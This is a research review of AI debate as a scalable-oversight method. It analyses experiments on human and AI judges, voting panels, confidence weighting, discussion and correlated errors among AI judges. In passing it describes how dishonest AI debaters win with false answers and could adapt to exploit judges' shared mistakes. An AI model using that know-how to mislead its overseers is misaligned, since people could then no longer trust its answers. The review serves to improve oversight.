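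Participants may still differ in how well they weigh arguments. If everyone had accepted the model's answers, everyone would have scored 75%, regardless of skill. Most participants probably relied heavily on the model, which would hide any differences between them. Experience in medicine, law or artificial languages had no significant effect on how much probability participants gave to the correct answers. But participants reported their own experience, and the result doesn't show that a practising surgeon would do no better on the surgery questions.

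A proper test would have the same judges decide debates in two unrelated subjects, and then check whether those who did well in one also did well in the other. It would take a lot of debates. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on average, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, and skill carries over perfectly. If each judge decides 50 debates per subject, luck adds a standard deviation of 5.7 points to each score. The expected correlation between the two scores is then

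5²/(5² + 5.7²) ≈ 0.44,

even though the true correlation is 1. With 200 debates per subject it would be about 0.76. At the eleven minutes per session that COVID-19 judges needed, 200 debates in each of two subjects would take each judge more than 70 hours. A small experiment that found a weak correlation would therefore tell us little.

### AI judges across subjects

Researchers know more about how accuracy varies by subject for AI judges than for human judges, because AI judges can decide thousands of debates. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had AI models judge debates on nine sets of questions covering reading, general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and the judges ranged from a much weaker model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

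Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it did less well when compared with the judge answering without help. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions where the debaters had no extra information, debate gave one intermediate judge a small advantage and another no reliable advantage, while the strongest and weakest judges did worse with debate than alone. On questions with images, which only the strongest judge could see, debate made no significant difference.

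These results fit the earlier evidence that debate works best when the judge can't see the story. Debate helps that judge by revealing hidden passages, but this doesn't help a judge who can see all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. Mathematics and logic questions, which require the judge to follow the reasoning, are closer to the situation debate was designed for.

The judges ranked in roughly the same order on all kinds of task, so judging ability does seem to carry across subjects for AI models. It's hard to say how far this applies to people, because these models differed enormously in general capability, and the better ones both reasoned better and knew more about every subject. Human judges would be much more alike, and the one who knew the most mathematics might not know the most history.

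Kenton and colleagues also studied debates in which the first debater argued for the answer it believed. That debater chose correctly 88% of the time on reading tasks and 71% of the time on questions with images. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when the debater had an opponent than when a consultant argued alone, but they also rejected more correct choices. These mistaken rejections matter more when debaters are better at the subject, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to reject.

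In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the results for the newer models show that the subject alone doesn't determine whether debate helps. Debate helped one of three pairings of debater and judge on programming problems, and both pairings on abstract puzzles. In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

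In these results, being able to solve a problem was different from being able to judge a debate about it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the abstract puzzles, yet a debate improved its score for classifying answers by 14 points. A smaller OpenAI model could solve 59% of the programming problems, but debate didn't detectably help it. The critic in that pairing was barely better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the proposed solutions much less often when a critic commented on them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that organisers should measure whether a judge verifies what debaters say, as well as how much it knows.

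Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. They rejected correct answers about as often in both. A critic could point to a specific input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it. Many subjects have no equivalent of running the program, so the same judge may be less able to use a good criticism there.

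A judge without subject knowledge is also vulnerable when both debaters are wrong. In an earlier coding experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, each debater defended its own solution. When neither solution worked, the AI judge recognised this only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. The judge seems to have assumed that if two confident debaters disagreed, one of them had to be right. Elasky and colleagues later dropped this format because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other's answers. Experiments in which one of the two answers is always correct can't reveal this weakness, but it matters for unsolved questions, where both debaters may well be wrong.

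AI judges are imperfect substitutes for people on questions where people have strong views. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of COVID-19 debates and human judges in 70.1%, but when GPT-4o judged the same sessions as the humans, it agreed with them only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree about 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated, so GPT-4o shared some of the human judges' mistakes and made many of its own. Giving GPT-4o a particular judge's background and COVID-19 beliefs raised its accuracy to between 77% and 79%, but it didn't agree with that judge any more often.

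### Experts or trained lay judges

Experience improves judgement in some professions much more than in others. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau compared findings from many fields and reported that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants tended to perform well, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers, parole officers and court judges tended to perform badly. The successful groups mostly dealt with stable, predictable things, faced similar problems repeatedly, and found out when they were wrong, whereas the others mostly had to predict human behaviour and got little useful feedback.

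Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposite views of expert intuition, reached a similar conclusion in 2009. They agreed that people can develop reliable intuitions if their environment contains regular patterns and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks usually can't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident doesn't prove that someone has the skill.

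Organisers can give debate judges plenty of practice and feedback by using questions with known answers, as Michael and colleagues did when they told judges the correct answer after every debate. However, the patterns judges learn may not last, because debaters trained on a judge's verdicts will change their arguments. If judges learn that dishonest debaters avoid direct quotations, for example, that lesson will stop working once those debaters learn to quote. Judges' training would therefore have to include new and stronger debaters regularly, and some of the feedback should come from debates that earlier judges got wrong.

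The case for expert judges is strongest where a layperson might misunderstand the question or fail to notice that both debaters are wrong. Experts can also check a technical step directly, so the honest debater has less to explain. *Confirmation Bias* acknowledges that the bias it reports might be weaker with expert judges, because they could evaluate the answers more easily.

But experts are more likely to have an opinion before the debate starts. That helps when the opinion is right, which it probably will be most of the time. Debate is most needed when an AI system has found something the experts don't know, and an expert who gives the new answer a 10% chance will need stronger arguments to accept it than a layperson who starts at 50%. Experts in the same field may also share a mistaken opinion, so a panel of them would repeat it. Experts are also expensive. Once AI systems know much more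 than any human specialist, an expert judge will have some of the same difficulties as a layperson.

Lay judges are easier to recruit in the numbers needed for practice and selection, and the story experiments show that they can reach high accuracy when the decisive evidence is short and easy to check. A sensible default would be to use trained lay judges where debaters can reduce the dispute to something a layperson can verify, and to have experts judge a sample of the same debates. If the experts keep disagreeing with the lay judges in one subject, the organisers should find out whether the lay judges are missing something or the experts are relying on what they already believed. The judges' written reasons would help show which, since an expert who has spotted a real error should be able to point to it in the debate.

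## The experiment with panels of human judges

Prior beliefs matter for panels too, because two people who share a mistaken belief can outvote a third who is right. Carro and colleagues ran the first debate experiment to combine the verdicts of human judges who had read the same debate. Panels of three chose the correct answer 43.1% of the time before reading a debate and 62.5% of the time afterwards, a gain of 19 percentage points. Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting, since a single judge reading the same kind of debate was right nearly 59% of the time. Voting seems to have added only about four points, and the experiment was too small to establish even that difference reliably.

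### One debate per person

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow closely, such as exascale computers, mirror molecules and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic, they wrote a true general statement and a false one. One such pair was about whether people have managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. They also wrote ten pairs of narrower statements per topic for the debaters to defend. In one of these, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

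Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the debates in advance. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither saw the other's speech until the round was over. Each had to argue from the general statement that fitted its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have ended up agreeing. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one had to maintain that no such aircraft really worked, and argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

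Participants were native English speakers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They first chose between the two general statements. Those who chose the true one counted as grounded judges and the others as erroneous judges. All participants then chose between the two narrower statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate, and answered again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Each person judged only one debate, so the judges were unpractised, unlike the New York debaters who had judged for months.

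The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and where one belief group was too large they removed some of its members at random. (The groups in their results add up to 493, and they don't explain the difference.)

### Single judges before and after

The share of people who chose the correct narrower statement changed as follows.

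| Condition | People | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The main result is a statistically significant rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But people in both discussion conditions also read a debate and answered alone before talking to anyone, so those answers repeat the same test. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one condition and 3.8 in the other, and neither rise was significant on its own.

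Combining the three groups gives a better estimate of how much debate helps a single judge. Of their 324 members, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Debate moved 58 people from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 from the right answer to a wrong one. If we treat each person as an independent case, chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a thousand. The benefit of debate is therefore fairly secure, but the gain is closer to ten percentage points than to sixteen. The group with the largest gain had also started unusually low, which left it more room to improve.

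Consultancy led more people to change their answers than debate did, but it corrected about as many people (16) as it misled (18). In total, 43% changed their answer after consultancy, compared with 25% in the main debate condition. Mean confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy and by 10 after debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a similar pattern with COVID-19 claims, where 35% to 38% of judges changed their answer after consultancy and 24% to 28% after debate.

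The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker if one looks only at final accuracy. It was 57.6% in one group and 48.8% in the other, and a nine-point gap between groups this small could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate surveys and changed the pay during the study, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In one condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who answered about the claim they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. That may be true, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the true accuracy of people who answered about the claim they had read about could be as much as 13 points higher than that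 of the other group.

### What voting added

Carro and colleagues formed the voting panels after collecting the data, so nobody knew they were on one. Each of the 72 panels consisted of three people who had read the same debate and answered alone. These people came from the main debate condition and both discussion conditions, and the researchers used the answers they gave before any discussion. The researchers could form panels afterward because the debates were finished transcripts.

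The majority was right in 31 of the 72 panels (43.1%) before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards. This change was statistically significant, which is evidence that debate helps panels. The test doesn't show whether a panel is better than one judge, because it compares the same panels before and after a debate.

We can separate the two effects by calculating how often a majority vote would be correct if judges like the 324 people above erred independently.

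| | Before debate | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 48.5% | 58.6% | 10.2 points |
| Majority of three, if errors are independent | 47.7% | 62.8% | 15.1 points |
| The 72 panels, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 19.4 points |
| The 72 panels, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.4 points |

Voting makes the gain from debate look bigger, because a majority vote lowers accuracy when individual judges are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time. Individual accuracy was slightly below 50% before the debate and above 50% afterwards. Near 50%, a majority of three independent judges magnifies any change in individual accuracy about one and a half times.

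The panel members' changes of mind fit this explanation very well. Debate corrected 43 of the 216 members and misled 15, a net gain of 13.0 points, and one and a half times that gain is 19.4 points. The paper doesn't report the members' individual accuracy, but if it rose from 45.4% to 58.3%, independent voting would have taken the panels from 43.1% to 62.4%, almost exactly what happened. On those assumed figures, voting lowered the panels' accuracy by about two points before the debate and raised it by about four afterwards.

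The four-point gain is what the jury theorem predicts for judges of this quality. The theorem also assumes that judges' errors are independent, but 72 panels are too few to test that assumption well. The panels would have been right about 58.6% of the time if the three members of each panel had always given the same answer, and 62.8% of the time if their errors had been completely independent. The 95% confidence interval for the panels' accuracy runs from about 51% to 73%, which includes both figures.

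Each of the hundred pairs of statements also had only about three readers. That was enough for panels of three, but not enough to test whether panels of five or seven would have done better.

### Two extra panels from confidence weighting

The abstract of the paper singles out weighted voting as the most accurate arrangement for human judges. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, devised the rule for groups of AI models that discuss a question. The panel's answer is the one with the largest total

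Σ *f*(*c*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the judges who chose that answer, *c*ᵢ is a judge's stated confidence, and *f* is a function that corrects for overconfidence. Carro and colleagues left out the correction and added up the raw numbers.

In a panel of three, this rule gives a different verdict from a plain majority only when one dissenter is more confident than the other two combined. That can't happen often, because average confidence after the debate was 67.5. Two judges at that level total 135, and a dissenter can report at most 100. The two judges in the majority must average below 50 for weighting to change the verdict.

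Weighting got 47 panels right and majority voting got 45. One of the two extra panels had a grounded majority, and the other had an erroneous one. If weighting reversed only those two verdicts, it would have had a one in four chance of getting both right by luck, so this is very little evidence that weighting helps. Chen and colleagues found that a plain majority vote worked well with their AI models, and that weighting by corrected confidence was only slightly better.

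The raw confidence ratings are also a questionable basis for weighting votes. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a 50 may not mean a 50% chance of being right. Organisers who want to weight votes by log odds would have to ask judges for probabilities instead.

### What the panel members believed beforehand

The panel members' initial beliefs made a far larger difference than the voting rule. In 36 of the 72 panels, at least two members had started with the correct general belief, and 30 of these panels (83.3%) reached the right verdict. In the other 36, at least two members had started with the false belief, and only 15 panels (41.7%) reached the right verdict. With weighted voting, the figures were 86.1% and 44.4%.

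Debate more than doubled the accuracy of the panels that started badly, which was only 19.4% beforehand. But erroneous judges remained below 50% in every condition. Across the three groups that read and answered about the same debate, grounded judges were right 70.2% of the time afterwards and erroneous judges 44.1%. At that rate, adding more erroneous judges makes a majority vote less accurate, and three of them voting independently would be right 41.2% of the time.

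From the same two figures we can work out what each mix of beliefs should produce if judges err independently once their belief is fixed:

- three grounded judges: 78.7%
- two grounded and one erroneous: 67.7%
- one grounded and two erroneous: 54.1%
- three erroneous judges: 41.2%

The actual gap between the two kinds of panel was 41.7 points, slightly larger than the predicted gap between panels whose members all agreed. Many of the real panels were probably mixed, which should have narrowed the gap, so something else may have widened it. An erroneous majority is most likely on topics where the false belief is common, and debates on those topics may also be harder to judge. If so, part of the gap comes from the topics, and swapping in a judge with a different belief would help less than the 41.7-point gap implies. With 36 panels of each kind, the excess could also be due to chance.

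In all ten topics, the true general statement also says that researchers have achieved something or are making progress on it, and the false one says that they haven't or that it can't be done. A participant who knew nothing about exoplanets or nuclear fusion but tended to believe in technical progress would count as grounded, while someone who distrusted such claims would count as erroneous, however well informed. The experiment may therefore have sorted people partly by optimism about technology. A set of questions in which half the supposed breakthroughs were false would show how much of the difference is due to knowledge.

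Organisers can't simply fill their panels with grounded judges, because they would need to know the right answer to tell who is grounded. A test on related questions helps only if knowledge of the field carries over to the disputed question.

The overall figure of 62.5% also depends on Carro and colleagues' choice to use equal numbers of panels with each kind of majority. If 80% of panels had a grounded majority and each kind of panel kept its accuracy, the overall figure would be 75%. If only 20% did, it would be 50%. The measured accuracy of the same voting rule can therefore vary widely with how many people already hold the right belief about a topic before the debate.

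### Discussion after the debate

In one condition, participants read the same debate, answered alone, and then met in a text chat. Each group had two to four participants and a coordinator, one of the researchers, who posted neutral prompts to get everyone talking. After three to ten minutes, the coordinator closed the chat, and each participant gave a final answer individually, without having to agree with the others.

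Before the chat, 80 of the 127 participants were right, and afterwards 79 were. Six people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and seven did the reverse. Average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, even though accuracy had not improved.

Participants may have had little to discuss, since they had all read the same 600 words or so, nobody was an expert, and the rules forbade looking anything up. Groups whose members already agreed had little reason to reconsider. About 90% of participants kept their answer, so the chats seem to have had little effect, good or bad. The result might be different if discussions were longer or if each member had read a different debate on the question.

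Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any arrangement with several judges. However, they scored voting by panel and discussion by individual, which alone favours voting. In the chat condition, participants' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate. If people with those accuracies had voted independently in groups of three, their panels' accuracy would have risen from 53.0% to 69.0%, a gain of 16 points rather than 11. A fair comparison would take a vote in each chat group before and after the discussion, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

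In the other discussion condition, one person joined two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned one model to each answer and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to people or to AI. Of the 105 participants, 57 were right before this discussion and 60 after it, a difference well within chance. Nine switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one. Because the two models argued opposite sides, participants were in effect reading a second, shorter debate, so it is not surprising that the discussion added little to the first debate.

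### Which verdicts to trust

Even if a confidence score makes a poor voting weight, organisers can use it to accept confident verdicts and set the others aside. Carro and colleagues tried this on people from the main debate condition and the chats between humans. They appear to have left out the least accurate group, the people who talked to AI models, so the starting accuracy here is 61.3%.

Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were correct 74.0% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Of those 60 verdicts, 45 were correct, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 63% and 84%. The other verdicts were correct 56% of the time.

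The filter therefore reaches a higher accuracy than any of the voting rules, but it leaves nearly three quarters of debates undecided. These judges were overconfident if one reads their scores as probabilities, since those who gave at least 85 were wrong a quarter of the time. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment were also overconfident at the top of the scale.

How to handle the undecided debates depends on why the judge was unsure. If the judge is hesitant about everything, a new judge would do about as well as usual. If the debate itself was confusing, more judges would probably also be right only about 56% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right only 59% of the time. To tell which explanation holds, one would need to check whether people who read the same debate tend to be unsure together.

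People who started out less confident also improved about four points more than the more confident half. They improved more wherever the researchers set the cutoff between the two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Changing one's answer looks like another useful signal in this experiment, but it would be risky to use it as a rule. Among the 324 people who read a debate and answered about it, those who changed their answer were right 70% of the time (58 of 83), and those who kept it were right 55% of the time (132 of 241). The pattern was reversed among mainstream judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where those who kept their answer after a debate were right 73% of the time and those who changed it 64%. These judges had started at 64% accuracy, so more of them had a correct answer to keep. A changed answer is a good sign mainly when most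 people start out wrong, and organisers won't know whether they did without an answer key.

### What a direct test would need

Carro and colleagues call their results with several judges preliminary. The obvious way to answer UK AISI's question about pooling responses is to assign some debates to single judges and others to panels, but that would be expensive. If one judge is right 58.6% of the time and a panel of three independent judges is right 62.8% of the time, the experiment would need about 2,100 single judges and 2,100 panels, or roughly 8,500 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

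Comparing each panel's verdict with the average accuracy of its own members requires far fewer people, because an easy or difficult question affects both sides of the comparison. About 350 panels would be enough, or just over 1,000 people. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can already make this comparison for the 72 panels, but the margin of error would be about ±6.5 points, which is larger than the expected gain. All these figures assume that judges' errors are independent. If judges of the same debate tend to make the same mistakes, the gain will be smaller and the experiment will have to be larger.

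A better design would have many more people judge each debate. With fifteen independent verdicts on one debate, researchers could form every possible panel of three, five or seven and average the results, so the findings wouldn't depend on how judges happened to be grouped. They would also learn which questions mislead most judges, and whether larger panels do worse on those questions. The number of questions matters as much as the number of judges, since even a thousand verdicts on ten debates would reveal little about other debates.

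The questions should also be harder. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were difficult only because the subjects were unfamiliar, and that answering them didn't take a long chain of reasoning. They also wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. For example, they counted as true the statement that 3D bioprinting has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but that depends on what one counts as an organ. If a few of the answers are debatable, a panel may have judged well even when its answer was marked wrong.

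The comparison should also include a single judge with three times the budget. For people who are right 59% of the time after reading 600 words, more practice or a longer debate might well raise accuracy by more than the four points that two extra judges seem to add. Some judges should also be told that they are on a panel, because people who know that two others will vote may take less care, or more, and panels put together afterwards can't show either effect.

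Finally, the debaters should have a chance to adapt to their judges. In this experiment they argued for assigned statements, didn't know what the judges believed, and weren't trained on the verdicts. To test whether panels are harder to exploit than single judges, researchers could train one set of debaters on single judges' verdicts and another on panels' verdicts. Fresh judges with more time and expert help could then check how often each set wins with a false answer.

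## Experiments with panels of AI judges

Comparing panels properly takes thousands of judges, which costs much less with AI models than with people. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. They could also choose the judges on each AI panel. For example, they could change one judge's belief while keeping the debate and the other judges the same, which nobody can do with people.

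AI judges are much more alike than people are. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and even models from different companies share many of them, so AI panels are a poor guide to how much accuracy a human panel would gain. They can still show what a voting or discussion rule does to a given mix of opinions.

### One AI judge at a time

The AI judges read the same kind of debates as the human participants, and the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop for Claude could be due to chance. The larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training, so they could learn little from the debate.

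The smaller models were also very sensitive to the order of the speeches. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first in each round and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

When debaters write their speeches simultaneously, as they did here, organisers can easily counter order effects by showing half the judges one order and half the other. A preference for the first speaker then no longer favours the same debater across the whole panel. This should work equally well for human panels.

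### Panels with assigned beliefs

To study panels that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed each judge model to hold either the true or the false general belief about the topic. Before the debate, 87% of the judges' answers to the specific question matched the assigned belief.

Panels had three or seven members, split 2–1 or 4–3 between the true belief and the false one. The majority held the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the rest. Every judge in the following panels was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.

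| Arrangement | Majority assigned the true belief | Majority assigned the false belief | All panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 3 judges | 95.5% | 12.1% | 53.8% |
| Majority vote, 7 judges | 91.9% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote, 3 judges | 95.5% | 15.2% | 55.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote, 7 judges | 81.3% | 42.9% | 62.1% |
| Discussion until agreement, 3 judges | 81.9% | 8.1% | 44.0% |

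The design kept the overall figures close to 50%, because panels mostly returned the belief that the researchers had assigned to their majority. Neither form of voting significantly improved on the panels' pre-debate verdicts.

Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy. A majority vote taken after the debate but before the discussion would have been right in 49.0% of these panels, while the agreed verdict was right in 44.0%. Almost all of the drop occurred in panels with a well-informed majority, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

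Some of this loss may come from the scoring. The researchers counted about 16 of the 386 panels as wrong because they never agreed. The net loss from discussion was 19 panels, so deadlocks could account for most of it if those panels had correct majorities. An organiser who needs a verdict would still see a deadlock as a failure, but could easily fall back on a majority vote.

The five-point fall within the panels forced to agree is a fairer measure of the harm than the ten-point gap between majority voting and forced agreement. About half of that gap existed before the discussion began, because the judges in the voting experiment happened to do better after the debate (53.8% against 49.0%).

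Increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no significant gain under any arrangement, but this is weak evidence against larger panels. In the jury theorem, a larger panel does better because it is more likely to contain a correct majority, but here the researchers fixed the majority in advance. The judges were also copies of one model, run at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. A panel of seven was therefore close to two judges with opposite instructions, one casting four votes and the other three.

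Confidence weighting looks better with seven judges because well-informed minorities overruled the majority more often. But the weighted panels were already right 63.1% of the time before the debate. The judges' confidence also depended mainly on their instructions. They were about ten points more confident when their answer matched their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. The result is therefore a poor argument for weighting human votes by confidence.

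### Voting and consensus in other experiments

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with consensus when AI models answer questions together without a separate pair of debaters. Three copies of a Llama 3 model played different experts and discussed a question. The group then either voted or kept talking until enough members agreed.

With a small version of the model, voting was 13.2 points better on average for reasoning tasks, and consensus was 2.8 points better for knowledge questions. This pattern mostly disappeared with a larger version. The biggest gap had been on murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the instructions for reaching consensus. The larger model followed them, and consensus did slightly better than voting on these tasks. The advantage of consensus on knowledge questions shrank to less than a point.

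Voting kept a large lead on only one task, which asked questions about a text that sometimes didn't contain the answer. With the small model, voting did better when the text contained the answer and consensus did better when it didn't. Requiring agreement may therefore make a group more likely to conclude that no answer is right. That could be useful in debates where both debaters are wrong, although nobody has tested it there.

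Kaesberg and colleagues also found that adding members slightly improved accuracy on one reasoning task, while adding rounds of discussion slightly reduced it. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every member wrote an answer before seeing anyone else's. It rose by 7.4 points when members also stopped conversing and saw only one another's answers from the previous round. Without these changes, the models tended to refine the first speaker's proposal. This is another reason to collect private verdicts before a panel talks, though the improvements come from the small model.

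*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) seems to give much stronger evidence against deliberation. Five small models each drafted an answer to a question. In the simple arrangement, GPT-4o read all five and picked the best. The alternatives ranked the drafts, scored them against a list of criteria, or had models defend them in a debate. The simple arrangement won 82.5% of the comparisons, while the best alternative, debate, won 13.8%.

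But GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so it was often deciding whether it preferred the draft it had already picked. A second, weaker AI judge agreed with GPT-4o 68.4% of the time. The questions had reference answers, but the main result is a win rate, not the share of correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o was fairly consistent in its preferences, but provides much less evidence on whether deliberation makes a panel less accurate.

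### Who gives way in a discussion

Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss a debate without having to agree, and scored each judge's final answer separately. Discussion barely changed accuracy in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 50.5% to 50.0%. In panels of seven copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, a statistically significant improvement. Mixed panels of three improved by 3.6 points, which was not significant.

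To explain the difference, the researchers looked at which judges changed their answers. In same-model panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority switched during the discussion, compared with 8.2% in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges switched and 5.1% of majority judges did.

In same-model panels, minority judges switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong, the opposite of what should have happened if good arguments had caused the switches.

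| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Same model, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Minority judges who were right gave in to the majority more often than those who were wrong, even though they had reported slightly more confidence. The researchers suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in a discussion between similar judges. This would be a problem for debate, which depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

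The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap between right and wrong minority judges in same-model panels was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It could also have come from the prompts, which told judges to argue sincerely from the assigned belief but to revise it if given strong reasons. A model might follow the first instruction more strictly when the belief is false. The reversal in mixed panels of seven is better supported, because the difference between mixed and same-model panels was highly significant.

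It isn't clear what made the mixed panels better. Their members came from different models and had different demographic personas, covering attributes such as religion, gender and political party. The researchers varied both at once, so either could be responsible. Mixed panels also entered the discussion with more correct answers, partly because their members were less likely to adopt the false beliefs. When most members are right, going along with the majority improves accuracy even if nobody weighs the arguments. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, so it is unknown whether discussion would have beaten a simple vote.

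### How many mistakes AI judges share

Mixing models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, but together they were worth only about two independent votes. That figure is based on the average correlation between any two models' errors on 1,000 sentence pairs, which was 0.39.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 32% of questions, about the average here. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10% of questions. With a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on 19%.

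All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and divided ones 63.1%. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence that a verdict was right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

Choosing models from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.44 for two models from the same company to 0.39. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

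The best single model matched or beat the panel on all four sets of questions. The set closest to judging a debate asked which of two responses was better, and on it the best model scored 95.5% and the panel 92.7%. But Kohli needed the answer key to know which model was best. On the sentence pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the average model about 67.5%, so an organiser without an answer key would have done better, on average, by using the panel than by picking one model at random.

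Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that most human annotators rejected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in a much larger comparison of 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key would produce some of this pattern, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

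This measure doesn't apply directly to debates, because two judges who are both wrong about a debate must have picked the same answer. The relevant measure for debates is how often judges are wrong together. The finding still matters because it suggests that many models tend to pick certain wrong answers, and a dishonest debater could learn to defend such answers.

Shared errors can make even a large panel's majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

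*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three leading models' errors in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research that used different questions. Surprising events also make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they reason differently.

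AI judges can also disagree a great deal when a question has no agreed answer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had six AI judges decide 60 debates about public policy. Different judges often reached different verdicts, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. Voting can reduce this inconsistency. But the side opposing the proposal also won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. Either opposing was easier or the judges shared a preference for it, and voting can't distinguish between these explanations.

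### Panels of people and AI models

If people and AI models make different mistakes, a panel with both might do better than a panel of either. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested this with news headlines, some genuine and some altered by swapping the group they described, such as women for men. They compared 18 AI models with people who had judged the same headlines in an earlier experiment. The models were individually more accurate than the people but less varied as a group.

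Averaging the models' answers could make their social biases worse, because many models leaned the same way. Giving each model a different weight for each type of headline improved accuracy and reduced bias. Groups that combined people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. However, the researchers learned the weights from headlines whose correct answers they already knew, which organisers can't do for questions without an answer key.

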